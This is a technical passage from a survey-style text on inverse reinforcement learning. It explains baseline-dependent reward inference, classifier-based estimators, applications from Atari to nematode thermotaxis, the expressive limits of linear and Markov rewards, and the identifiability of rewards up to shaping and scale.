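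The calculation gives the same answer from both starting states only because the odds of reaching a good machine are the same from each. If the caretaker reached a good machine 80% of the time from a good one but 60% from a worn one, γ[V(good) − V(worn)] would have to equal both ln 4 and ln 1.5, so no reward that depends only on the state would fit. Observed transitions can therefore contradict the model, whereas a full table of rewards r(s, a) fits any policy that takes every action some of the time. With ten states that can all follow one another, the log has 90 independent probabilities, which the model has to fit with only nine value differences.

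A failed test doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The 80% and 60% would fit perfectly if a worn machine, left alone, became good only 27% of the time.

### Estimating the log ratio by classification

Dvijotham and Todorov's estimator, OptV, chooses V to make the observed transitions most probable, given that π(s' | s) is proportional to b(s' | s) exp[γV(s')]. The problem is convex, and a formula gives the reward from V, so OptV never has to solve the agent's decision problem. Dvijotham and Todorov tested it on ordinary grid worlds with obstacles, which are not linearly solvable, using exact visit frequencies instead of samples. The resulting policy was 6% worse than the optimal policy on the grid of size 9 and 0.3% worse on the grid of size 40. Maximum entropy IRL took about 20 times as long to reach the same answer.

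The likelihood in OptV depends only on how often the subject enters and leaves each state, not on which arrival follows which departure. Those pairings could refute the model, but the fit does not use them, so the analyst has to check the model separately by comparing the odds from different starting states.

OptV also needs a formula for the baseline and a sum over every possible next state, which is impractical with many continuous variables. *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation*, a patent by Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya, replaces the formula with a sample of baseline transitions:

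1. Label the observed transitions 1 and the baseline transitions −1.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell them apart. With samples of equal size, its log-odds for a pair (s, s') estimate the log ratio of the two probabilities.
3. Regress the log ratio on features ψ of the two states, in the form w_q·ψ(s) + w_V·[γψ(s') − ψ(s)]. The first part is the reward and the second comes from the value function.

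For example, 100 observed transitions from a good machine would contain 80 to good and 20 to worn, and 100 baseline transitions would contain 50 of each. The classifier's log-odds would be ln(80/50) = 0.47 and ln(20/50) = −0.92, as before. The regression can separate reward from value because V is evaluated at both the current and next states, while q is evaluated only at the current state.

There is one complication. The classifier sees pairs, so its log-odds also reflect how often each source visits the starting state. Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, handles this with a first classifier that sees only the starting states and gives a correction f(s). A second classifier then gives each pair the score

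f(s) + q(s) + γV(s') − V(s),

where q and V are neural networks. Training this classifier fits the reward and the value together, so the separate least-squares step is no longer necessary.

### Video games, Reversi and balancing poles

Uchibe first applied the method to six Atari games, using 1.5 million frames of play by three people. A player who acted at random lost too early to provide a useful baseline, so Uchibe instead took each state from the human games, applied one random action and recorded the next state. The human and random transitions therefore had the same starting states, and no correction was necessary. This sampling requires the ability to restart a game from any moment, which isn't possible with a live animal.

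In all six Atari games, a reinforcement learner improved fastest when it used the game's own score as its reward and started from the inferred value function. Learners that used the inferred reward ended with lower scores, although in Enduro and Seaquest they slightly outscored the people who supplied the data. These results therefore support the inferred values more than the inferred rewards.

The inferred reward did better in Reversi. The data were 100,000 observed transitions from the winners of games among three programs and 100,000 baseline transitions from games between two random players. A learner that used the inferred reward and values learned faster and won more often than one rewarded only for winning. Uchibe suggests that the inferred reward helped by giving the learner information throughout the game. Fitting the reward took 4.5 hours, compared with 38.5 hours for a neural-network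 version of maximum entropy that repeatedly solves the decision problem.

Neither test compares the inferred reward with a true one. Uchibe and Doya made that comparison for a simulated pendulum, with 300 observed and 300 baseline transitions. Their method had smaller errors than OptV in all four settings, and cross-validation selected the true discount factor, about 0.94. That selection must have depended on the features or penalties they chose, because the transitions determine only the product γV, so every discount factor fits equally well when q and V are unrestricted. In the caretaker example, γ = 0.9 would give a reward difference of 1.54 instead of 2.77.

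They also fitted rewards to people balancing a pole, using only the movements of the pole and its base. Five of the seven subjects managed the task. For one of them, the reward fitted to trials with a 73 cm pole best predicted that person's held-out movements with both that pole and a 29 cm one. This is modest evidence that a reward fitted to states alone can carry over to a changed task.

### Worms on a temperature gradient

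*Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues, 2018) applied a version of OptV to the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Worms raised at 20°C with plenty of food later seek out that temperature, and worms starved at 20°C avoid it. The researchers placed 80 to 150 worms at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end, with its middle at 17, 20 or 23°C, and tracked them for an hour.

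They described a worm's state by two features, the temperature T and its rate of change dT. They left out position because a worm doesn't know where it is on the plate. The baseline was inertia, in which T changes at the rate dT and dT stays constant, both with Gaussian noise. They chose the amount of noise by cross-validation and added a penalty that kept the value function smooth. On simulated data, this penalty reduced the error on held-out data by 88%.

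For fed worms, the inferred value was highest at 20°C with no change in temperature. Below 20°C the value was higher for warming, and above it for cooling, a pattern Yamaguchi and colleagues call directed migration. The value was also high when the temperature stayed constant at any level, which they call isothermal migration. Starved worms kept isothermal migration but lost directed migration, and their inferred value was lower at 20°C than at the surrounding temperatures. They appeared to use only the temperature itself to escape 20°C. Worms without AFD neurons, which sense changes in temperature, also lost directed migration and moved towards the cold.

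The researchers checked the result for fed worms in four ways:

- A model with both features predicted held-out movements better than one with temperature alone (p = 0.0002).
- Simulated worms that followed the fitted model gathered near 20°C from starting points of 15, 20 and 25°C.
- In 1,000 artificial temperature records with the same autocorrelation as the real ones, neither pattern was as strong as in the real data (p < 0.001 for each).
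- Both patterns appeared again in a strain that lacks a different pair of neurons and behaves normally on the gradient.

These checks make it unlikely that the patterns are noise. They provide weaker evidence about sharp turns, which contribute few data points and showed no relation to the inferred values. None of the four checks replaced the inertial baseline with another kind, which matters most for isothermal migration. The temperature changes fastest when a worm heads straight up or down the gradient, so dT tends to drift back towards 0 when a worm turns at random. With a baseline in which dT persists, this drift would be mistaken for a preference. The artificial records reduce this risk somewhat, because they preserve the autocorrelation that such turning produces.

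### Animal tracking in 2026

The worm model assumes one fixed reward for the whole hour. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) allow the reward to switch or drift. For mice hunting crickets, they inferred a small set of objectives that the animals switched between during a trial. For mice learning a labyrinth, they inferred how the rewards changed with experience. Their models also predicted held-out actions, so this work uses data on actions as well as states.

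Ecologists often analyse tracks with step selection functions, which compare each step an animal took with steps it could have taken. *Behavioural state inference from movement and environmental data* (Bouderbala, Nicosia and Fortin, 2026) combines these functions with a hidden Markov model, which divides a track into unobserved behavioural states. The method selects among a few states that ecologists specify in advance.

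A standard step selection function weights each available step by the exponential of a score for where it leads. The optimal transition in a linearly solvable process has the same form, with γV(s') as the score. If an animal plans ahead in that way, its score for a place includes what the place leads to, so it doesn't equal the reward for being there. For the caretaker's machine, the difference in scores would be ln 4 = 1.39, half the difference in reward.

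### How the reward depends on the baseline

Dvijotham and Todorov present a unique reward as a major advantage of their framework, but it is unique only once the analyst has supplied the baseline. In the caretaker example, the same log gives very different rewards under different baselines:

| Baseline chance that the next machine is good | Inferred reward, good minus worn |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.55 |
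| 50% | 2.77 |
| 80% | 0 |
| 90% | −1.62 |

In the last row, the caretaker appears to prefer worn machines, because machines left alone would be good even more often.

Kohjima, Matsubayashi and Sawada (2017), in *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Solvable MDP*, prove that the reward and the baseline cannot both be identified from observed transitions. A reward of zero everywhere always fits if the baseline equals the observed behaviour. They therefore put prior distributions on both and assume that several agents share a baseline. When explanations fit equally well, the result depends on the priors. The paper tests the method on records of car journeys in Yokohama.

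A uniform baseline, which Uchibe and Doya suggest when nothing better is available, also affects the inferred rewards, because it depends on how the states are divided. Suppose the sensor divided worn machines into two equally common grades. A uniform baseline would then give a good machine a probability of one third instead of one half, and the inferred reward difference would rise from 2.77 to 4.16, even though the caretaker's behavior had not changed.

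The meaning of the divergence also depends on the baseline. With the worms' inertial baseline, it is the penalty for changing course. *Value-complexity tradeoff explains mouse navigational learning* (2020) compares each mouse with a naive one that doesn't know where the platform is, so the divergence measures the information the animal needs to choose its actions. Uchibe calls the dependence on the baseline a major limitation. Uchibe and Doya's later method, from *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2021), compares the expert with the learner's own behaviour, which changes as it learns. This is useful for imitation, but it doesn't show how the expert would have moved without a goal.

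Comparisons between two groups are safer. If both have the same baseline, subtracting one group's identity from the other's removes it:

log[ π₁(s' | s) / π₂(s' | s) ] = Δq(s) + γΔV(s') − ΔV(s),

where Δ means the first group's function minus the second's. A classifier trained to distinguish the two groups' transitions can therefore estimate the difference between their rewards without any baseline data. For the worms, this means that the contrast between fed and starved animals is more secure than either group's reward, provided that hunger doesn't change how a worm moves when it isn't steering.

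## What linear and feature-based rewards can and cannot represent

Yamaguchi and colleagues described a worm by its temperature and how fast that temperature was changing, so the reward they inferred could depend only on those two quantities. Every choice of features limits the result in this way, whatever the data. With features φ₁ to φ_k, the fit can return only sums of the form w₁φ₁ + … + w_kφ_k, a set called the span of the features. For the machine, a reward function is a list of four numbers, one for each state-action pair. One feature can represent only multiples of a single list, and representing every list requires four independent features.

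The span of the features only has to contain a reward that leads to the same choices as the agent's actual reward, not the actual reward itself. The operator has two choice rates, 80% and 25%, so two suitable features are enough. One feature for "good" and one for "worn" cannot reproduce these rates. If the reward depends only on the state, the log-odds of running a worn machine are always twice the log-odds of running a good one, but the observed values, ln 4 and −ln 3, have opposite signs.

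### Linear in the weights

Because features can be curved, a linear reward can still have a peak. If a worm's reward were w times its temperature T, the worm could only want to be as warm as possible or as cold as possible. With T² as a second feature, weights of 40 and −1 give

40T − T² = 400 − (T − 20)²,

which is highest at 20°C. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend linear rewards on these grounds: the features can absorb the curvature, while the weights stay readable and easy to fit.

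The full table, with one feature per state-action pair, can express any r(s, a) but needs far more data. If the machine had 1,000 levels of wear instead of two, the table would have 2,000 weights, and a log of 2,300 rows would supply about one row per weight. Rows at wear levels 500 and 502 would not help estimate the reward at level 501. A single feature equal to the level of wear would need one weight and would predict the reward at every level, but the predictions would be right only if the reward changed linearly with wear.

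### A missing feature

Suppose the analyst gives the machine's reward one feature, "runs", which equals 1 whenever the operator runs the machine, good or worn. Running then has reward w in both states and repairing has reward 0, so the two states have the same value and the modelled operator must run the machine at the same rate in both. The log has 1,400 runs in 2,300 rows, a pooled rate of 0.61, and maximum likelihood gives w = ln(1,400/900) = 0.44. This positive weight represents a mild preference for running the machine in either state, although the operator in the log repairs a worn machine three times out of four.

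Matching discounted feature totals, starting from a good machine, gives a weight of 0.84 instead, because discounting emphasises the early steps, when the machine is more often good. With the right features and unlimited data, the two criteria agree. A large gap between them therefore suggests that something in the model is wrong.

Comparing predicted and observed rates in each state makes this error obvious. The error is harder to detect when the list of features is only partly adequate. If the analyst includes "runs while good" but leaves out "runs while worn", the best-fitting weight is 1.87 instead of 1.72, and the model predicts running rates of 82% and 34%. The weight on the included feature partly reflects the effect of the missing one, as in any regression with an omitted variable. If the operator also responds to something outside the log, such as a noise from the gearbox, comparing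 rates by recorded state will not reveal it.

### Correlated features

Correlation between features makes their estimated weights less precise. In an ordinary regression, a correlation of ρ between two features multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²). This makes the standard errors 3.2 times as large at a correlation of 0.95 and 7.1 times as large at 0.99. For rewards, the correlation that matters is between feature totals. Paying a toll and driving on an empty road never happen at the same moment, but if one reliably leads to the other, their totals move together. The limiting case, in which the weights aren't unique, is the Hessian condition of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour.

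Penalising the absolute size of the weights shortens the list of features but does not resolve the ambiguity between near-duplicates. When two features are nearly the same, the penalty tends to keep one and set the other's weight to zero, and which one it keeps can depend on noise in the sample.

Even a precisely estimated weight may not correspond to a motive. Shi and Knox give the example of "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction", which are both ways of saving time. If trip time is missing from the features, a driver who cares only about time will appear to dislike traffic and construction. The fitted weights may predict the driver's usual routes well, but they will undervalue a road that is busy yet fast.

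To avoid such duplication when designing a reward, Shi and Knox start from a diagram of which variables cause which. A variable counts as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the diagram and all of them are covered. An algorithm then finds the minimum-cost selection that covers everything the designer cares about. This suits a designer, who already knows the goal, but an analyst trying to discover the goal needs observations in which cause and effect do not occur together, such as the busy but fast road.

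### Rewards built from combinations

Some preferences concern combinations of properties. For example, a driver may like to go fast except near police cars. Suppose the reward is w₁ × fast + w₂ × police, where each feature is 1 or 0. Going fast is better away from the police only if w₁ is positive, and going slowly is better near them only if w₁ is negative. No weights satisfy both conditions, but some do if the product fast × police is added as a third feature.

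Thirty yes-or-no properties already give 435 such pairs, too many to add without some way of selecting them. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents FIRL, an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It first looks for a reward that makes the expert's actions optimal and stays close to what the current features can express. It then fits a regression tree to that reward. Each branch of the tree is a logical conjunction, such as "fast and close to a police car", and becomes a new feature. An analyst can read these conjunctions and, as Levine and colleagues intended, apply them to other environments.

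Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with other methods on a simulated highway. The expert in this test, the "lawful" driver, did not speed in the right-hand lane:

| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Distance from expert's feature totals | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| Boosting, starting from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
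| Maximum margin planning, linear | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Boosting, starting from all features | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

The boosting method also builds new features, by training classifiers to distinguish the expert's path from the best path under the current reward. It did no better than the linear method when it started with every available feature, which Levine and colleagues attribute to the many irrelevant features. When it started with a single relevant feature, it matched the expert's average speed exactly but sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, so it had missed the rule that defined the expert's behaviour.

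FIRL's weakness is its assumption that the expert never makes mistakes. It has to invent a feature to justify each slip. A later paper by the same researchers, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, therefore combines flexible rewards with the maximum entropy model of a noisy agent. A Gaussian process is a way of fitting a smooth function of unknown shape. Situations with similar features get similar rewards, and the similarity of two situations x and x' is

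k(x, x') = β exp[ −½ Σⱼ λⱼ (xⱼ − x'ⱼ)² ].

The fit estimates the relevance λⱼ of each feature j along with the reward. If λⱼ is near zero, feature j has almost no effect on the reward. The reward at x is a weighted sum of the similarities between x and a set of reference situations. For a given similarity function k, it is therefore linear in the weights, with each similarity acting as a feature. The individual weights are hard to interpret, but the relevances show which of the original features matter.

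Levine and colleagues tested the method on a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects scattered across it. A cell's reward was positive if it was near objects of two particular colours, negative if it was near only the first colour, and zero otherwise, so the reward again depended on a combination of features. Given 16 or more example paths of eight steps each, the Gaussian process consistently found rewards that led to behaviour as good as the true reward did, while the linear and tree-based methods did worse.

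In the highway test with police cars, the Gaussian process with discrete features was only slightly better than the other methods on the stretch of road that supplied the data, but much better on new stretches. The other methods had relied on the wrong features, and their rewards still worked on the original stretch. Good predictions in the original environment are therefore weak evidence that the features are right. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose problems that are hard for linear rewards, and they expect linear methods to do about as well when the analyst already knows good features. The Gaussian process also needs more computation, which grows in each step with the cube of the number of reference situations, and its search can stop at a solution that is only locally best.

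Neural networks remove the need to list combinations or reference situations, but they have many more parameters. Arora and Doshi note that a nonlinear reward can take any shape, which makes the space to search very large. A network's parameters don't correspond to named properties, so an analyst has to test the reward on examples to learn what it favours. Adding a network may improve results little if the features are already rich, as happened when Barnes and colleagues added one to the segment weights in Google Maps.

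Recent work tries to make learned rewards readable again. The method in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* automatically picks a compact set of state features for simulated robots and fits an explicit reward to them. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the reward as a computer program. An evolutionary search keeps and revises the programs that best account for the expert's trajectories. The researchers report accurate rewards on simulated robots, on grid worlds with written instructions and on tasks in Android apps. A person can read and check the finished program, and the language model's general knowledge supplies concepts that a short log could not. That knowledge can also mislead an analyst who wants to know a particular agent's goals, because the language model is likely to propose the goals that people usually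 have in such situations. A program with sensible variable names can also look more certain than the data warrant.

### Aims that depend on history

All these methods enlarge the set of functions of a single transition. Some aims lie outside that set however flexible the function is. Suppose a diner wants fish once a day, at lunch or at dinner but not at both. The state is the meal. Let l₁ and l₀ be the rewards for having fish and not having it at lunch, and d₁ and d₀ the same for dinner:

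| Day | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Fish at lunch only | l₁ + γd₀ |
| Fish at dinner only | l₀ + γd₁ |
| Fish at both | l₁ + γd₁ |
| No fish | l₀ + γd₀ |

The first two rows and the last two rows have the same sum, l₁ + l₀ + γ(d₁ + d₀), so the two days the diner likes can't both be worth more than the two the diner dislikes. Adding features does not help, because the argument already allows any reward for each combination of meal and choice.

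Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use an abstract version of this example to prove that some aims cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the current transition. Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. They also found an efficient way to check a given case. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so requiring one set of policies to be equally good, and better than another set, puts linear conditions on the reward. A linear programme then either finds a reward that meets them or shows that none exists. When they drew sets of acceptable policies at random in environments with a few states and actions, nearly every setting they tried produced some sets that no reward could express. The share of such sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike.

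A model can fit the data well even when the diner has an aim of this kind. Suppose the diner decides at random each morning which meal will have the fish. A table of separate transitions shows fish at half the lunches and half the dinners. Maximum causal entropy fits this table perfectly with a reward of zero for everything, which describes a diner with no preferences. The fitted model predicts two fish meals or none on half of all days, which never happens. Because lunch determines dinner, the order of the rows contains evidence against the model, but shuffling the table destroys that evidence.

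The limits apply to preferences among many policies. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any single policy that always takes the same action in a given state is optimal under some reward. For example, a reward can fit a diner who always has fish at lunch and never at dinner, but it may be wrong about what the diner would do if the restaurant ran out of fish at lunchtime.

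### Several objectives and attitudes to risk

Suppose an operator cares about output and safety, and judges a plan by whichever total is lower. One plan has totals of 4 for output and 0 for safety, another has 0 and 4, and a third has 2 and 2. The operator prefers the third. Under a linear reward with weights w₁ and w₂, the third plan has value 2w₁ + 2w₂. This is halfway between the values of the other two plans, 4w₁ and 4w₂, so it can't exceed both.

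Skalse and Abate prove a general result. If preferences among policies depend only on the totals of several rewards, a single reward can express them only when they amount to a weighted sum of those totals. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out

- strict priorities, such as safety first and speed only to break ties,
- counting how many targets a policy meets,
- maximising one total while keeping another above a minimum.

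In many of these cases, a single reward can still identify the best policy. A large enough weight on safety will usually give the same optimum as a strict priority on safety. But that reward will not rank the remaining policies correctly, because a large enough gain in speed always outweighs a small loss of safety. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because nobody finds the optimal policy in complex environments, so a reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

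Markov rewards are similarly limited in representing risk aversion. A person may prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe this with a utility function that rises less and less steeply. A feature can apply such a curve to the reward at each step, for example by taking the square root of a day's earnings, but not to the total. Skalse and Abate show that if two rewards rank all possible trajectories identically, and γ is at least 0.5, their totals differ only in scale and by a constant. No reward therefore has a total equal to the square root or the logarithm of another reward's total. Intuitively, whether such a person should take a gamble depends on how much they have already earned, and a Markov reward does not track that.

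Skalse and Abate also consider aims about what remains possible, such as "always be able to return to the start". If the dynamics are known, the analyst can list the states from which the agent can return and reward it for staying in them. If a door locks or a bridge opens, the list changes, so the reward has to change even though the aim is the same. Rewards that depend on the next state have the same problem, which the next section covers.

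### Enlarging the state

The usual reply is that the state left out necessary information. If the state at dinner includes whether the diner had fish at lunch, a reward of 1 for choosing differently at dinner expresses the aim exactly. If a task has a definite end and the state includes the amount earned so far, a reward given at the end can be any function of the total.

This works, but the number of states can grow very quickly. Suppose the diner's aim covers a week of 14 meals. By the last meal there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible histories, and a log would contain very few examples of each. A count of the fish meals so far takes only 14 values. It is enough if the diner wants, say, four a week, but not if the diner dislikes having fish twice in a row. The analyst has to guess what the agent keeps track of, which is again the problem of choosing features, and the log must preserve the order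 of events. If the state were the complete history, nearly every row would have its own state, and the reward could fit any behaviour in the log but would not predict new behaviour.

Even with an enlarged state, no reward can represent the preferences of the operator who judges plans by the lower of two expected totals. Choosing between the first two plans by a coin toss at the start gives expected totals of 2 and 2, which this operator prefers to either plan. But under any reward, even one that depends on the whole history, the value of the coin toss is the average of the two plans' values, so it can't be higher than both.

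### Constraints instead of rewards

An agent may also avoid something because it is forbidden or impossible. Under softmax choice, any action with a finite reward has some chance of being chosen, so a strict prohibition corresponds to a reward of minus infinity. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that a simple reward plus a few hard constraints often explains behaviour better than one complicated reward, which may fail after small changes.

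Suppose an operator maximises output subject to a limit on an average, such as a quota on the expected number of breakdowns. If the dynamics are fixed, a single linear reward with the right penalty for breakdowns makes the operator's policy optimal. The penalty reflects how much extra output one more permitted breakdown would allow. It is zero if the operator would meet the quota anyway, and it can change when the machinery does, so it doesn't measure how much the operator minds breakdowns.

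To infer prohibitions, Shah and colleagues use the maximum entropy model, in which the probability of a path is exp(w·f)/Z and Z is the sum of exp(w·f) over all permitted paths. Forbidding a state that no recorded path visits leaves the numerators unchanged and makes Z smaller or leaves it the same. The recorded paths therefore never become less likely, and any avoided state is a candidate for a constraint. For N paths from agents with the same reward, the log-likelihood rises by

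−N log P(a path avoids the state),

where P is the probability under the model without the new constraint. With 20 paths, the gain is 13.9 for a state that half of all paths would otherwise cross, but only 2.1 for a state that one path in ten would cross. The algorithm adds constraints until the gain falls below a threshold that the analyst sets.

Shah and colleagues tried this on a 6 × 6 grid with ten paths from a simulated walker that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks. Neither could enter water. The paths were not labeled by walker, and the algorithm estimated both sets of preferences together with the shared constraints. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that neither walker had crossed.

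## Different rewards that fit the same transitions

Suppose an analyst has every advantage. The log is so long that counting gives the policy and the dynamics exactly. The reward is a full table with no missing features, the analyst knows the discount factor, and the agent really does follow softmax choice. The log still does not determine the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form that GenPQR uses,

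r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + c(s) − γ E c(s')

where c(s), the value of state s, can be any function of states.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward table has nk entries. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n numbers remain undetermined. In the machine example, the table has four entries and two log-odds can be estimated from the log, which leaves the value of a good machine and the value of a worn one undetermined.

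### Potential shaping, S'-redistribution and scale

If two rewards fit the same policy, subtracting one formula from the other removes log π and leaves c(s) − γ E c(s'), where c is now the difference between their state values. With Φ = −c, the change to the reward of a single transition is

γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 as a way to help reinforcement learners without changing what they should learn. To see why it leaves behaviour alone, add up the extra reward along any trajectory:

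[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each potential except the first appears twice with opposite signs, so all but the first cancel. The agent can't influence where it starts, so the total for every plan changes by the same amount and the ranking of plans stays the same. The entropy term does not involve the reward, so the argument also covers maximum causal entropy. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which Φ is the same in all states.

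When the reward may depend on the next state, it can also be changed by S'-redistribution, which is any change that keeps the expected reward of each state and action the same. The reward can be higher for one outcome of an action and lower for another, as long as the two changes balance when weighted by the observed probabilities. The reward for a transition that never happens can take any value. The machine's reward, written as R(s, a, s'), has eight entries, and three of them are for impossible transitions, such as a repair that leaves a worn machine worn.

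Skalse and Abate prove that unlimited data determine the reward up to these two kinds of change, alone or combined, under either maximum causal entropy or Boltzmann-rational choice. Their proof assumes that the agent can reach every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result for maximum causal entropy to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also take any values on a set of states and actions that the agent visits with probability zero.

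All this assumes that the noise level α is known. If it isn't, the transitions don't determine the scale of the reward either. An operator who earns 3.43 for running a good machine and has twice the noise level produces the same transition probabilities as one who earns 1.717. Comparing the sizes of two people's fitted rewards therefore requires an assumption about how noisy each person's choices are.

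The set is larger for an agent that is exactly optimal. The log then shows which actions are best but not by how much, so equalities become inequalities. Choose any function ψ as the values of the states. A reward fits if

r(s, a) + γ E ψ(s') ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for the optimal actions and only for those. Imagine an operator who always runs good machines and always repairs worn ones. Even if the analyst fixes the reward for every repair at zero, any positive reward x for running a good machine fits, combined with any reward below 0.4x for running a worn one. Under softmax choice, fixing the repairs leaves a single reward.

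Skalse and Abate show that optimal behaviour reveals which policies are best but generally not how the others rank. It always reveals the full ranking only in environments with one state and two actions. If the agent takes only some of the tied best actions, even the set of best policies remains uncertain.

### The reward log π

Setting c to zero gives r(s, a) = log π(a | s), GenPQR's starting point. This reward fits any policy that takes every action some of the time, including one that chooses actions by flipping a coin. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the agent has a goal or plans ahead.

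The formula involves neither the dynamics nor the discount factor. The reward log π therefore fits under every discount factor, so we cannot tell from choices alone how patient the agent is. An agent with this reward would also behave the same way however its environment changed, so using log π to predict behaviour under new conditions just reproduces the old policy.

### Three rewards for one machine

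Each reward in the table below makes the operator run good machines exactly 80% of the time and worn ones 25% of the time. The first is log π. The second sets the reward for every repair to zero, as in the earlier sections. The third sets the reward for repairing a worn machine to −1 and for repairing a good one to zero. The second-to-last column gives the share of worn machines that the operator would run if repairs stopped working on them, and the last column gives the share if the discount factor rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

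| Reward | Good, run | Good, repair | Worn, run | Worn, repair | Repairs fail on worn machines | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log π | −0.223 | −1.609 | −1.386 | −0.288 | 25% | 25% |
| Repair always worth 0 | 1.717 | 0 | −0.438 | 0 | 39% | 17% |
| Repair worth −1 when worn | 1.967 | 0 | −0.938 | −1 | 52% | 13% |

Once repairs fail, a worn machine stays worn whatever the operator does, so the choice depends only on the immediate rewards. Its log-odds are

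−1.10 + 0.5D,

where D is how much more a good machine was worth than a worn one before the change. D is 0 for the first reward, 1.32 for the second and 2.32 for the third. In the log, an operator who repairs a worn machine gets two things at once, the repair itself and a good machine afterwards. The operator's choices show only their combined worth. According to the third reward, running a worn machine is slightly more pleasant than repairing it, and the operator puts up with repairs for the sake of what follows. According to the other two, the operator prefers repairing even for its own sake.

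Rewards that fit the same transitions can also lead to different predictions if they depend on the next state. Running a good machine earns 1.717 on average and wears it out half the time. A reward of 3.43 earned only when the machine stays good fits the log perfectly, and so does a reward of 3.43 earned only when the machine wears out. If a better lubricant cut the chance of wear to one in ten, the predicted share of the time that the operator runs good machines would be 95% under the first reward, 58% under the second, and 84% under a flat reward of 1.717 per run.

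The two kinds of change also interact. Potential shaping on its own is harmless under any dynamics, because the cancellation above works along every trajectory. The third reward is the second plus shaping with Φ(worn) = 1, which subtracts 1 whenever the machine starts a step worn and adds 0.5 whenever it ends the step worn. If the reward were recorded for each transition, a failed repair would earn −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the prediction would be 39%, the same as for the second reward. The prediction is 52% because the table records an average over the old next states. For a worn machine under repair, the old next state was always good, so the table has no entry for a failed repair.

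### What the data do determine

The ambiguity does no harm within the same environment if the behavioural model is right. As noted for GenPQR, all rewards that fit the transitions then rank policies in the same order.

The three rewards also give the same predictions when a known amount is added to the reward and the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, because they still differ only by shaping. For example, under all three, a bonus of 1 for each repair would lower the share of good machines that the operator runs from 80% to 62%, and the share of worn ones from 25% to 14%. Changes in taxes and prices are often of this kind. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, with little past variation from which to predict the effect of a cut. The researchers instead estimated what drivers want under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. If a bonus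 is in money, the analyst also has to know the scale of the reward, that is, how many units of reward a krone is worth.

The log also determines the difference in reward between two actions with the same consequences. If the operator could repair the machine with either of two parts, and both always gave a good machine, the future rewards would cancel and the log-odds of choosing one part over the other would equal the difference in their immediate rewards.

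These guarantees depend on exponential discounting, in which each extra step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor. Psychologists often find that people discount hyperbolically, so a one-day delay matters more to them if it starts today than if it starts a year from now. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that for such agents, IRL generally cannot recover enough about the reward to identify even the correct optimal policy.

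### Why no guarantee covers new conditions

To measure how far apart two fitting rewards can be once the environment changes, Skalse and Abate define a distance between rewards, called STARC, that first removes everything that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, namely shaping, S'-redistribution and scale. In their standard version, the distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1, the maximum, when their rankings are exactly opposite. They prove that a small distance guarantees a small loss from optimising one reward in place of the other, and that a large distance means a large loss is possible.

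Their transfer theorems concern rewards fitted under one set of dynamics and used under another. If the dynamics differ at all, even slightly in a single state, then for any policy, some of the rewards that fit it are at distance 1 from each other under the new dynamics. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, as long as the agent's actions have some effect on the next state.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the first result with a walker on a slippery grid, who steps in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slides to one of the neighbouring diagonals. One reward function gives 3 for each straight step to the right and 0 for diagonal steps. Another gives −3 for a straight step to the right and 3 for each diagonal step that goes right. Both give 1 on average for trying to go right. If steps to the left get the same rewards with the signs reversed, the two functions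 fit the same behaviour. When the ground dries and every step is straight, the first reward is higher for going right and the second is higher for going left.

The machine example shows why a tiny change in the transition probabilities is enough. If the reward rises by k when a good machine survives a run and falls by k when it wears out, the two changes cancel on average at a 50% chance of wear. At 49%, they add 0.02k on average, which is 20 if k is 1,000 and −20 if k is −1,000. Either far outweighs the original 1.717. Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. Shaping designed for a discount factor of γ₁ leaves (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s) uncancelled at each later state when the agent discounts by γ₂, and this term outweighs everything else if Φ is large enough.

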